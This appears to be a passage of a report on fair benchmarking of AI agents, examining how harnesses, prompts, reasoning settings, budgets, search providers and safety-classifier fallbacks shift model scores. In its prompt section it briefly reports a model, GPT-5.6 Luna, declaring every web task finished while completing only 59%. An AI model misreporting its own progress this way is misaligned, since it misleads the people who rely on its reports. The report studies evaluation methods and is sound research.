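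Each score comes from a single run, so some of the interaction is noise. With 300 tasks and success rates near a third, noise would add at most roughly 3 points to the interaction, which leaves the other 16 or so unexplained. The ten settings cover only seven models, all released in 2025, and newer models may be less sensitive to the harness.

To illustrate cost differences, the HAL team compares GPT-5 in SeeAct, which cost $171, with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, which cost $1,577 and scored two points lower. These runs differ in both model and harness. With the model held fixed, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 6.4 times as much in Browser-Use as in SeeAct, and GPT-5 cost 4.3 times as much, while GPT-4.1 was slightly cheaper in Browser-Use. The dollar figures also need correcting, because the software counted some responses twice and exactly doubled the reported cost of the affected models, according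 to a notice of 5 October 2026 on HAL's leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*. HAL has not yet recalculated the figures. Depending on which of the two models was affected, the ninefold gap could be from about 5 to 18 times. The costs also leave out discounts for cached text.

Some interactions are just incompatibilities. When OpenAI removed a setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini, several harnesses stopped working with those models until the HAL team repaired them. On AssistantBench, the benchmark required an empty answer when the model couldn't find the information, but the harness required an answer with a separate field marked "false". Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the grading program counted the explanation as a wrong answer. A model that followed the benchmark's instruction avoided the penalty, so two models that were equally good at browsing could get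 different scores.

### Other evidence from web tasks

Enomoto and colleagues found another interaction between model and harness when they compared page formats on browser tasks. HTML helped the stronger models and hurt the weaker ones. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Starace looked for such an interaction on GAIA by running five models in three harnesses, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. According to a summary of Starace's study in *Mingbird* (2026), a study of harnesses for small models, changing the harness moved a single model's score by up to 28 points.

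In Starace's regression, the direction of the effect also varied by model. In the main analysis, switching from the first harness to the third improved the reference model's results but worsened those of Haiku, Anthropic's small model. The same switch helped GPT-5 much less than it helped the reference model. The size of the effect also depended heavily on which data the analysis included. In a second analysis, on a different subset of the data, the coefficient for the third harness's benefit to the reference model fell from 1.29 to 0.08.

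GAIA scores don't always depend much on the harness. HAL's page *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)* lists the model at 50.3% in a harness built for web research and 49.7% in a general-purpose one.

Harnesses can also differ in what they encourage the model to do. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), the harness lets the model hand parts of a question to copies of itself. On 200 BrowseComp questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% in an existing research harness and 50.0% in the same harness with a command for delegating work. It scored 57.7% in the full harness, which also instructs the model to delegate, brief the copies thoroughly and cite sources in their reports. Most of the gain came with the instructions, and the model delegated more often when it had them. The harness's developers ran this test on only one model, so it shows that a harness can affect BrowseComp scores but not whether other models would gain as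 much.

Many more web scores are public, but few help separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's. Most come from complete systems that differ in prompts, commands, observations, retry rules and training data all at once, as Guo and colleagues point out for WebArena.

### The argument that harnesses matter more than models

Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks with models of similar ability, HV is often as large as MV or larger. A model receives only what the harness puts in its context, and it keeps nothing between steps except what the harness sends again. When a command fails, the harness determines whether and when the model gets an error message. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't recover from a failure that never appears in its context. Long tasks have more chances for this to happen, and each undetected failure can spoil later steps.

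This reasoning fits browsing well, since a model that gets no error message has to guess why a click failed. But the argument only shows that a bad harness can hold a good model back. Measurements are needed to establish how often this happens with the harnesses people use.

Most of the measurements that Zhang and colleagues cite are from coding. On the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's own. HAL's leaderboard compares a specialised coding harness with a general-purpose one on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, another set of coding tasks. The two harnesses' scores differ by 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini. The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of the HAL team's 12 comparisons on that benchmark.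 These large effects mostly show how much scores fall when the harness doesn't suit the task. Two harnesses that both suit it may differ much less.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own comparison, testing each of three models in each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the average success rate over two runs, in percent.

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
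|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

HV averages 18.5 and MV averages 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. The design makes a high ratio likely, because the team chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built the harnesses to differ widely. The minimal harness never retries a failed command or shortens the context, while the full one does both, checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. They also concede that "comparable" is hard to define, because the leaderboard positions they used to pick similar models also depend on harnesses.

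Zhang and colleagues also argue that the interaction between model and harness is large enough to make rankings unreliable, but their own grid is weak evidence for this. Its three parts are 0.6 for the model, 16.7 for the harness and 1.8 for the interaction. Every model did worst in the minimal harness and best in the full one. They count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

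For comparing models, whether a harness affects them all equally matters more than how large the effect is. If a better harness raises every model's score by about the same amount, as it nearly does here, comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading, but comparing scores from a shared harness is fair. HAL's web results are a bigger problem, because the gaps between models depend on which harness they share.

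### Small effects on success, larger ones on cost

Other comparisons find that the harness makes little difference to success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points, and with 50 tasks even the largest difference is barely distinguishable from chance. The models differed by not much more, at 4 to 10 points.

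Vats and Golev found a far larger difference in token use. For each task it solved, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose with either model. These counts come from the harnesses themselves, and Goose's look too low. They average about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, although a model normally has to process the instructions and earlier conversation again each turn. Vats and Golev list differences in counting as one possible cause, and these may explain a good part of the gap.

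*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks in which agents without internet access produce the spreadsheets, slides and reports that junior investment bankers make. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 in the same three harnesses, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. Running time varied more than scores did. GPT-5.2 took 1,771 seconds per task in OpenHands and 977 in OpenCode, and it scored slightly lower in OpenHands.

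The most careful of the coding studies, Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a terminal. It also repeated many runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary on their own. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, and so did rerunning the same harness. On the remaining tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models.

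Liu and Han did find larger effects for particular pairs of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. This gap coincided with answers that hit the maximum output length, which OpenCode left unfinished. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Costs also depended on the pair. For some models the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest, and for another it cost three to four times as much.

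The table applies the variance formula to the published scores of all five comparisons. It uses the average where a study reports several runs.

| Comparison | Tasks | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | live web | 10 × 2 | 21.5 | 0.4 | 18.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | coding | 3 × 3 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| Vats and Golev | terminal | 2 × 3 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
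| Lau and colleagues | office | 2 × 3 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Liu and Han, easier tasks | coding | 4 × 3 | 84.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The model part is so large in the last row because the four models are very unequal, with average scores from 69% to 94%. Zhang and colleagues' thesis doesn't cover models this far apart, so the result doesn't refute it. Vats and Golev's two models are closer together, and the harness part and the interaction together are almost as large as the model part. That agrees with the cautious version of the thesis, in which the harness's effect is comparable to the model's. Lau and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it, since the tasks are long, the two models are only about 3 points apart, and the harness still matters less than the model.

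Of the five comparisons, HAL's has by far the largest interaction, possibly because web harnesses differ more from one another than coding harnesses do. Most coding harnesses let the model run terminal commands and read the output as text, whereas SeeAct and Browser-Use give it quite different views of the same page. This explanation is only a guess, since it rests on a single such grid for web tasks.

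Larger surveys of harnesses can miss interactions between model and harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pools scores from many benchmarks and finds a gap of 45 points between the best and worst models and 9 points between the best and worst harnesses. The statistical model behind these figures has one term for the language model and one for the harness, but none for the combination of the two. If a harness helped half the models by 10 points and hurt the other half by 10, its estimated effect would be zero.

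In very small studies, a few tasks can change the score by a lot. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a change of harness moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 27 points, or 4 tasks out of 15. The study estimates the noise of a single run at 2 tasks.

### Four harnesses on six benchmarks

*When Agents Fail*, also from October 2026, has the largest grid, although none of its benchmarks tests web browsing. Its core is 35,472 scheduled attempts. Three models (MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) each ran in four harnesses (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi CLI and Codex CLI) on six benchmarks, four times per task. The next table gives the variance parts, calculated from the average scores.

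| Benchmark | Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 | repairing code | 84 | 110 | 51 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | terminal work | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| VitaBench | customer services | 73 | 4 | 2 |
| LOCA-Bench | planning with long contexts | 44 | 311 | 106 |
| ClawMark | office work over several days | 103 | 105 | 149 |
| AgentSkillOS | producing files | 34 | 174 | 91 |

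The harness accounts for more of the score than the model does on three benchmarks, about as much on two, and far less on VitaBench. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% in Codex CLI and 12.7% in Pi CLI. These results support Zhang and colleagues much more strongly than the other studies do, but they include large interactions between harness and model as well as large harness effects.

VitaBench is probably the exception because its team switched off the harnesses' own tools, so every model could act only through the benchmark's commands. That left a harness fewer ways to affect the outcome. A web test that gives every model the same browsing tool may be closer to VitaBench than to the other five, although harnesses with the same tool can still manage the context differently.

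No harness was best for every model. OpenCode was best for MiniMax and Kimi, but Codex CLI was slightly better for Qwen. The study rates each harness by how close its scores come to the best score each model achieved in any of the four, counting only runs that ended normally with a result the judge could use. OpenCode was first overall with 87 out of 100, and it stayed first when the team left out any one model or benchmark. DeepAgents was last with 64.

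*When Agents Fail* and Liu and Han used the same 45 coding tasks but got very different results, and much of the difference comes from the harnesses. OpenCode is the only harness both studies used, and their scores for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in it are close, at 22% and 24%. The big gaps in *When Agents Fail* come mainly from Codex CLI and DeepAgents, which Liu and Han did not test. Kimi, for instance, solved 49% of the tasks in OpenCode and 11% in Codex CLI. At least part of that gap comes from runs that broke off or produced nothing to grade, because Kimi finished with a usable result in Codex CLI much less often than the averages for the model and the harness would predict.

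The code that connects a harness to a benchmark can matter as much as the harness. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which one harness scored 19.1% with minimal connecting code and 73.4% with complete code. A very large harness effect is therefore a reason to read the logs before drawing conclusions about the model.

A normal ending doesn't rule out a problem either. On ClawMark, Kimi scored only 12 in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI, against 70 in OpenCode, although at least 99% of its runs in the first two ended normally. In 40% of the Pi CLI runs, the model stated a next action in its reasoning but gave no command in its reply. These runs scored only slightly lower than the others, so the missing commands can't explain the low scores, and the study doesn't identify the cause.

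Harness effects might shrink as models improve, because a capable model can work around a clumsy tool. Zhang and colleagues reject this idea, arguing that developers keep redesigning their harnesses instead of removing parts. Liu and Han's results give it some support, since their strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in all three harnesses. However, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a large harness effect on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for carrying hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and at most 62.7% in a neutral one.

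## Setting up a comparison that treats models equally

The same harness can help one model and hold back another, so a tester can't assume that any harness is neutral. Which harness or harnesses to use depends on what the comparison is for. The tester then has to decide which other conditions to hold equal, and check that they are.

### Three designs

| Design | Harness | Question |
|---|---|---|
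| Locked harness | the same one for every model | Which model does better under these conditions? |
| Makers' harnesses | each model in its maker's own | Which product does better? |
| Factorial comparison | every model in each of several | How much do the model, the harness and the pairing contribute? |

A buyer choosing between finished products needs the second design. *When Agents Fail* includes two such products alongside its main grid. On the 45 coding tasks, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI solved 65.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness solved 70.6%. This suggests that DeepSeek's product is slightly better at these tasks, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

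A factorial comparison can separate the two. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, published scores for 24 pairs of model and harness on 152 web tasks. The tasks run on six mock Russian-language sites, such as a marketplace and a rail-ticket service, and a program decides success from each site's own log of events. Three of the models ran in the same three harnesses, with these success rates in percent:

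| | OpenManus | Browser Use | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.2 | 71.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.1 | 78.9 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.2 | 70.4 | 62.5 |

Each harness has a different winner, so a tester who tested with only one harness could have declared any of the three models the best, depending on the harness. The variance formula gives 7 for the model, 66 for the harness and 44 for the interaction. Some of the interaction may be noise, since each model-harness pair ran only once and Luna's lead in OpenHands is only eight tasks. The conditions also weren't quite equal, because in OpenManus and Browser Use, DeepSeek received only text, while the other two models also received screenshots.

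According to Zhang and colleagues, the smallest useful factorial comparison runs each of two models in each of two harnesses, with the same task order, environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules throughout. The harnesses should differ in something likely to matter, such as how they shorten the context or report errors. Larger grids quickly become expensive. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), one pass through Online-Mind2Web cost over $450 on average, though a counting error inflated some of HAL's figures. At that price, running six models in three harnesses would cost about $8,100 without any repeat runs. Because of this expense, most testers use the same harness for every model.

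### The case for a locked harness, and the main objection

When every model runs in the same locked harness, a difference in scores can't come from better retry rules or a better search command. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, gives another reason to avoid commercial harnesses: they change between releases, and nobody can reproduce an old score after an update. Its own harness runs identical code for every model, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules.

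A locked harness doesn't have to be the best one available. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) reports low absolute scores on WebShop, a simulated online shop, because its shared code isn't tuned for shopping. It argues that the comparison is still fair because every system runs through the same code. That is true only if the shared code lowers each system's score by about the same amount.

A locked harness may not treat models equally. Models learn to use tools in training, and a harness that resembles a model's training tools may give that model an advantage. For example, OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models with a particular browsing tool. A model that learned with different commands may make more mistakes with this tool, and its score will then understate what it can do in other harnesses.

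Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in *EvoX* that fits this objection. They ran six models in six harnesses on 132 tasks, mostly coding but including 21 questions from GAIA. Codex had the lowest overall score of the six harnesses, at 49.6%, but the highest with OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra, at 80.2%. Claude Code was the best harness for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex led EvoX, the next-best harness named, by only about two tasks. With the other five models, it trailed EvoX by roughly eight points on average, which is clearer evidence of the pattern. A tester who used Codex for every model would have made GPT-6 Astra look further ahead than it is.

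The cause could be the models' training, or it could be that OpenAI wrote Codex's prompts with its own models in mind. The study can't separate these explanations. It also comes from the company that makes EvoX, which finished first overall by 0.3 points.

Other evidence suggests that the distortion is often too small to change a ranking. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long AI research tasks, first all in Claude Code, then each in its maker's harness, then all in OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order all three times. But on a scale from 0 to 1, Kimi's average score was 0.055 higher in its maker's harness than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5's was 0.019 higher. Running every model in Claude Code therefore exaggerated Claude's lead. A distortion of that size could easily change the order of two models whose scores are close.

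### Four ways to answer the objection

One option is a minimal harness with a few general commands that no maker designed for its own model. *Claw-Eval* uses one and checks whether its command format favours Claude. Across 14 models, the harness rejected 3.3% of commands as malformed, and three models from other makers had lower rejection rates than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the format probably doesn't favour Claude. Claude could still have other advantages, because a model can write valid commands and still use unfamiliar tools badly. A minimal harness also penalises models that depend on retries or reminders.

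A tester can instead adapt the harness to each model, with equal effort for each. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, adapts its harness for some models. Most models get a default prompt, but Kimi gets one that follows its maker's published guide, and some models have extra tools such as a Python interpreter or Google Scholar. The adapted prompt probably gives a better picture of what Kimi can do. The extra tools are harder to justify, since a model with Google Scholar has access to a source that the others lack.

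It is difficult to measure whether a tester has put equal effort into each model's prompt. A workable rule is to give every model the same number of prompt revisions, tried on the same practice tasks, none of which appear in the test. Without such a rule, the model the tester likes or knows best will probably get the most attention.

Testing in a second harness can show whether a ranking depends on the first. In *When Agents Fail*, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% on the coding tasks in Codex CLI, but lost by 32.2% to 62.8% in OpenCode. Results from either harness alone would have looked clear but been misleading. A tester who can't run the full test twice can repeat part of it in a harness that presents pages differently. If the order changes by more than chance would explain, the tester should publish both results instead of picking one.

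*When Agents Fail* also tested a way of choosing a shared harness. It picked the harness that worked best for two of its three main models, checked how well that harness suited the third, and repeated this with each model as the third. The choice was OpenCode every time. OpenCode was the best of the four harnesses for two of the models, and for Qwen it was 2.7 points behind Codex CLI on the study's 100-point scale. This suggests that a harness chosen on some models can serve others well, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three models.

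Readers of any comparison need to know what harness it used. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that lists the limits on steps and time, the commands and their error messages, the rules for shortening the context and for retrying, what the harness logs, how it checks answers, and which actions need permission. Comparing two cards shows where the setups differ, but not how much each difference affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure may not stop a tester from choosing the harness that suits a favoured model. Choosing the harness before seeing any scores would make that harder.

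### Checking what the model receives

Two harnesses whose configuration files specify the same model and reasoning level can still send different requests to the company that serves the model. In *EvoX*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore pass the requests through a shared gateway and inspect them. They sort the conditions of a comparison into three groups. "Locked" conditions follow a rule set in advance, such as the limit on output length. "Shared" conditions, such as the model version and the budget, have one value within each comparison. "Native" conditions, such as the prompt and commands, belong to each harness and are left unchanged.

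That scheme compares harnesses. To compare models, the tester has to hold the native group equal as well.

The model can also change during a test. The HAL team found that some providers replaced a model's weights without changing its name, and that resellers could serve compressed versions of a model under its usual name. A tester should record the provider, the exact version and the dates of the runs, and avoid testing one model in March and another in June.

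### Prompt, commands and search provider

Emelyanov and colleagues provide a rare measure of how much prompts matter. Their OpenManus setup controls the browser with Browser Use but replaces Browser Use's prompts. With the new prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 11 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 11 and DeepSeek lost 8. Giving every model the same prompts therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A prompt may do harm by leading a model to declare unfinished tasks finished. With the OpenManus prompts, Luna declared every task finished but had completed only 59%.

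The benchmark's prompt and the harness's prompt can also contradict each other. In HAL's AssistantBench runs, they gave conflicting instructions about what a model should return when it couldn't find the answer. AssistantBench's prompt also instructs models not to guess. The HAL team found that this lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because its confidence was low. If wrong answers aren't penalized, such a test favors models that guess anyway. To catch these problems, testers should read the full prompt the model receives, not just the part in the harness's files.

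Examples in the prompt also need checking. HAL's team had to discard one harness for customer-service tasks because its worked examples came from the benchmark.

The commands should have the same names, error messages and output limits for every model. When a model can't accept screenshots, the tester can either withhold them from all models or report two comparisons, one with text only and one that gives each model everything it can use. The text-only comparison tests the models on equal input, while the other better shows what each can do in practice.

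The search provider also affects scores, by different amounts for different models. *K-BrowseComp* tested two models on 100 of its questions with two search providers, and repeated the test for one provider with double the search limit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Perplexity, 10 searches | Perplexity, 20 searches | Exa, 10 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 29 | 28 | 17 |
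| K-EXAONE-236B | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemma's lead | 17 | 12 | 2 |

The prompt, grading and harness code were the same throughout. The changes of one to four questions may be chance, but Gemma's loss of twelve is harder to attribute to chance. Gemma appears much better than the other model with Perplexity, but the two are nearly level with Exa. Makers often test their models with their own search service, so a gap between two makers' scores may partly come from the difference in search engines. The browser's location belongs on the same list of conditions, because sites can show different content in different countries.

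### Context limit and reasoning effort

On long searches, the harness has to make room in the context, for example by compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes BrowseComp runs in which compaction started at 50,000 tokens and a run could use up to 10 million tokens in total. Raising this limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens clearly improved the scores of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5 also gained from a higher limit, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Using the lower limit for every model would therefore have made the gap between old and new models look smaller.

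The tester also has to decide when compaction starts. If it starts at the same number of tokens for every model, a model with a very large context gets no benefit from the extra space. If it starts at a fixed share of each model's context, that model keeps its advantage but may also cost more per step. Either rule can be fair, depending on whether the tester counts a large context as part of the model's ability.

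Other harnesses discard the context when it fills up and start the search again. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports 66.0% with this method on 200 BrowseComp questions. Discarding needs no summary, so the score depends less on how well a model summarises. A comparison that uses compaction for one model and discarding for another therefore tests them on different skills.

Most current models also have a setting for reasoning effort, usually with names such as "low", "high" and "max". The names look comparable across makers, but they aren't. Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) presents version 2.1 of Browser Use Bench, updated on 29 October 2026. It has 180 long tasks on live websites, and the same judge scores every run from 0 to 100 against a list of weighted criteria. Here are two of the models at three settings, with the cost per task in brackets:

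| Effort | GPT-6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |
|---|---|---|
| low | 63.3 ($0.44) | 74.0 ($0.12) |
| high | 79.4 ($1.86) | 73.6 ($0.15) |
| max | 71.5 ($4.71) | 75.0 ($0.22) |

DeepSeek leads GPT-6 Sol by almost 11 points at low effort, trails by 6 at high effort, and leads again at max. From low to max, GPT-6 Sol's cost rises more than tenfold, while DeepSeek's rises less than twofold. Setting every model to "max" would have put GPT-6 Sol at a disadvantage, because it cost more and did worse at that setting. In HAL's 2025 runs, more reasoning also failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, and Anthropic switched off Claude Opus 4.6's extended thinking on BrowseComp because the model did better without it.

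Browser Use's main ranking lists each model at its best setting, but Browser Use tried six settings for GPT-6 Sol and only one each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best of six scores tends to be higher than a single score, because six runs give more chances of getting lucky and of finding the right setting. A fairer method is to choose each model's setting on practice tasks and then run the test once at that setting.

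### One agent or several

A harness can also run copies of a model as a team, with one dividing up the task and the others doing the research. After Anthropic corrected both scores for leaked answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 86.57% as a team, a gain of about 36 of the 1,266 questions.

The two setups had different token budgets. The single agent could use 10 million tokens in total. In the team, the coordinating copy had no search tools and a limit of 1 million tokens, and each helper had a context of 200,000 tokens. Anthropic gives no total for the helpers, so the team's gain could come from dividing the work or from more searching.

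*Step 3.5 Flash* reports a similar gain on its 200 questions, from 66.0% for a single agent to 68.5% for a team. The difference is only five questions and could be due to chance alone.

Studies that equalise the budget are less favourable to teams. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, adding a second agent as a critic raised the WebShop score from 0.245 to 0.267. With 80 tasks the gain wasn't statistically clear, and the critic version made more model calls. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave one agent and a chain of agents the same allowance of reasoning tokens. On FRAMES, a set of questions that each need several facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash got these results:

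| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | Chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3% | 46.2% |
| 500 | 48.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 50.7% |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 51.6% |

The chain was far ahead with an allowance of 100 tokens and barely ahead with 500, while the single agent led at 1,000 and above. At 100 tokens, though, the chain wrote almost four times as many visible words as the single agent, so the two may not have done equal amounts of work. The study compares token allowances because it found the reported token counts unreliable.

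A multi-agent score for one model and a single-agent score for another don't show which model is better. On WebArena, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0% as a single agent, and the best multi-agent system listed reached 74.3%. Anthropic calls the multi-agent scores "not directly comparable".

### Limits on steps, tokens, time and money

Every test needs some limit, and each kind of limit favours a different kind of model. A step limit favours models that do a lot in each step, by thinking for longer or by writing a program that performs many clicks. A token limit favours models that use few tokens, even if each token is expensive. A spending limit favours cheap models, which can make more attempts within the budget, and a time limit favours models that run on fast servers.

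Emelyanov and colleagues ran four models in Browser Use. Among the three with a published cost, the winner depends on how they are compared. Each figure per solved task is a model's total, including its failed runs, divided by the number of tasks it solved.

| | Tasks solved | Steps per solved task | Minutes per solved task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 108 of 152 | 13.4 | 5.2 | 21.9¢ |
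| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 120 of 152 | 18.0 | 9.9 | 6.9¢ |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 107 of 152 | 15.3 | 8.4 | 3.0¢ |

Of these three, DeepSeek solved the most tasks, Gemini needed the fewest steps and the least time, and Luna was the cheapest. A tight limit on steps or time would probably have helped Gemini, and a tight limit on money would probably have helped Luna. These averages aren't enough to predict the exact scores under tighter limits, because a model may work differently when told its limit.

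Giving each model the same number of tokens is different from giving each the same budget in dollars, because token prices vary between models. At the prices HAL used in September 2025, one dollar bought about 67,000 input tokens from Claude Opus 4.1, 800,000 from GPT-5 and 10 million from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The HAL team listed the models with the best accuracy for the tokens or dollars they used. Claude Opus 4.1 made the list on three of eight benchmarks when measured by tokens, but on only one when measured by dollars. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, which improved its position in any ranking by cost even though the model had not changed. A published cost should therefore come with token counts and the date of the prices.

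A full cost figure includes more than tokens. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds the price of tool calls to the price of tokens:

$$\text{cost} = \text{tokens} \times \text{price per token} + \text{tool calls} \times \text{price per call}$$

Browser Use counts only the first part and leaves out the cost of search, the browser, the judge and the machines that run the test. The omission matters most for cheap models. Browser Use's own model, BU fast, scored 72.9 at 11 cents a task, while the top model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 81.3 at $1.92 a task, about 17 times the cost. If search and the browser added 10 cents a task to each, GPT-6.1 Sol would cost just under 10 times as much as BU fast.

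Browser Use also tested its own model, BU fast, in a different harness, the Browser Use harness, while the other makers' models ran in BrowserCode. The tasks and the judge were the same, so the comparison with BU fast is fair between products, but it can't show how good BU fast is as a model. The company points out that nothing scored higher at the same price or below. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 74.0 for one cent more.

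Equal limits can also affect harnesses very differently, which matters for factorial comparisons. In *EvoX*, 113 of the 691 runs in the harness Pi hit the time limit, compared with 2 in Hermes. Claude Code reached the spending limit 40 times and EvoX 14 times. Vats and Golev found a similar pattern in coding harnesses. With both models they tested, OpenHands tended to run out of turns and OpenCode out of time, so a tighter turn limit would mostly hurt OpenHands.

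The tester also has to decide what happens when a run reaches its limit. *LiveBrowseComp* allows 250 steps and then tells the model to answer with what it has, which rewards good guesses. Emelyanov and colleagues give unfinished runs a zero, so models benefit from stopping in time. *EvoX* fails any run that hits the time limit, even if the work passes the final check. However, its published counts imply that a run that hits the spending limit still succeeds if its work passes.

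A high limit may add little except cost. In *When Agents Fail*, the most expensive 5% of Qwen's coding runs in Pi used about 83% of that pairing's tokens, and nearly all of the pairing's tokens went into failed runs. A lower limit would have saved a lot of money and probably lost few successes. But low token use isn't always efficient. Kimi used few tokens on the same study's office tasks and scored only about 12 out of 100. The safest approach is to run with a high limit, record when each success occurred, and calculate what the scores would have been with lower limits. This works best if the model doesn't know the limit, because otherwise it may pace itself.

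### When another model supplies the answer

Equal conditions also require that the model being tested handles every prompt itself. Testers couldn't assume this with Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic screened each prompt with classifiers that flagged questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused flagged prompts sent through Anthropic's programming interface, unless the tester had switched on a fallback that sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically, and only a separate log entry showed the switch.

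Evaluators handled this differently. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers in Fable 5's score, which affected about 8% of tasks in its main index. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The choice made little difference on its overall index, where Fable 5 scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

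Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. On these, Fable 5 passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On all tasks, including those where Opus 4.8 had helped it, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days.

The right choice again depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. Scores with the fallback show what a customer gets with it switched on, and scores that count refusals as failures show how the product performs without it. Scores on only the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone come closest to measuring the model itself, but those tasks leave out whole subjects, so every rival needs to be scored on the same ones.

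Browsing makes the problem harder to spot, because a run can involve dozens of model calls and the harness adds text from web pages to each prompt. A harmless question could lead to a page on virology that sets off the filter halfway through the run. The tester can't tell which model produced the score without a log of which one answered each call.

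## How a changing web changes the test

Two models with the same harness, prompt and limits can still encounter different web content, because live websites change between runs and respond differently to different visitors. Content drift is any change in web content over time that alters a task's difficulty or correct answer.

A change to a website can add noise to a comparison between models or favour one of them. An outage at a random time adds noise, because every model is equally likely to run into it. But if a site removes a feature on Wednesday, a model that ran on Tuesday has an advantage over one that ran on Thursday. The same kind of change can have either effect, depending on when and from where each model ran.

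| Change | Noise or advantage | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| A task expires | lowers every score if the models run together; otherwise favours the model that ran first | models that used to solve the task now fail it, often at the same page or at the step limit |
| The correct answer changes | can favour a model that remembers the old answer over one that reads the page | several models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, and the page supports them |
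| A site gets a new design | can favour one model or one form of observation | failed clicks and longer runs on that site |
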